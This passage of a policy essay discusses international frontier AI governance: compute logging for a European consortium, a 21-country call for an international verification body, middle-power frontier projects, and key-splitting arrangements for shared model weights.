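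A log has to cover the machines that do the training, and many of EUROPA's may not be shared. Clubic reports that the consortium gets up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year and can also use Domyn's own cluster of 5,760 Blackwell chips. By Axner's count, 2.5 per cent is about 760 chips now, or 1,440 once the new ones arrive. If each Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as a EuroHPC chip, Domyn's cluster has ten to nineteen times as much computing power as the public share. A log of EuroHPC's machines alone could therefore miss most of the training.

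### What governments have asked for

Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of the most capable AI models on 22 September 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess the risks. Governments would agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. The signatories also want UN members to consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

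The proposed body would be closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency than to a shared project. It would own no model or data centre, so it would have to check what other people's computers were doing. Harack and colleagues estimate that this kind of checking is about five years away. Using capability levels as the trigger for convening members avoids one problem with a FLOP limit, which goes out of date as algorithms improve. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, so the body might not convene its members until a dangerous model already existed.

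The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Three of Forethought's nine founders are among them, including the one that would hold 52 per cent of the votes. At least four other founders did sign: Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. Among EFAI's members, Germany, Finland and the Netherlands signed but France did not.

A country that refuses to sign may still cooperate in another way. France helped launch EFAI ten weeks later, and in the week of the statement Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. But a new body without the United States or China would have little power over many of the companies it most needed to check.

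### Can middle powers reach the frontier?

Countries other than the United States and China could build a shared project of their own, but sceptics doubt that it would ever produce a leading model. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, shares this doubt and points to years of failure to get close. Europe has the money and the industry but lacks a leading laboratory and the chips to train a frontier model. Coming second is also not very profitable, and Leicht cites xAI, which now rents its computing power to a competitor, Anthropic. Private investors are therefore unlikely to fund the project, no government could afford it alone, and the United States might put pressure on anyone who tried.

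Leicht himself replies that a country may want its own AI models, even at a loss, if its economy and defence depend on them. In 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for reasons of domestic cybersecurity, and US allies lost access as a side effect. Leicht thinks that governments willing to commit everything plausibly have enough energy, talent and money, and perhaps enough chips. He says readers can take his plan either as a proposal or as proof that it would never work.

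Money seems to be less of an obstacle than commitment. The EU, Canada and Australia, Leicht's most likely members, have a combined annual output of roughly $25 trillion. The trillion-dollar run that Forethought expects by the end of the decade would cost them about 4 per cent of one year's output, and governments have spent more than that in emergencies. EFAI's first phase is worth about a thousandth of the cost of such a run.

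EFAI plans to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science rather than compete directly in that race. The commercial value of this work is too distant for many investors. Leicht complains that EU institutions turn grand ambitions into underfunded basic research, and his complaint fits EFAI fairly well. But if today's methods stall, a laboratory that has studied alternatives might catch up cheaply. It would then have a valuable model that took few chips to train and that others could easily run, which would make a leak more serious. A small budget is therefore a poor reason to postpone the rules on keys and release.

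Leicht worries most that members of a coalition of middle powers would defect. Washington could offer one member new data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. He also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He wants members to bind themselves in advance to committing most of their money, staff and infrastructure.

Splitting the keys could limit the damage if a member defects. Suppose the EU held two key shares and Canada and Australia one each, with three needed to open the weights. No member could open them alone, and Canada and Australia couldn't open them without the EU. If Canada left, the EU and Australia would still have the three shares they need. If Australia then left, the EU's two shares wouldn't be enough, so the remaining members should issue new shares as soon as a member leaves. The coalition should also avoid putting most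 of its chips in Canada or Australia, although Leicht considers both attractive hosts.
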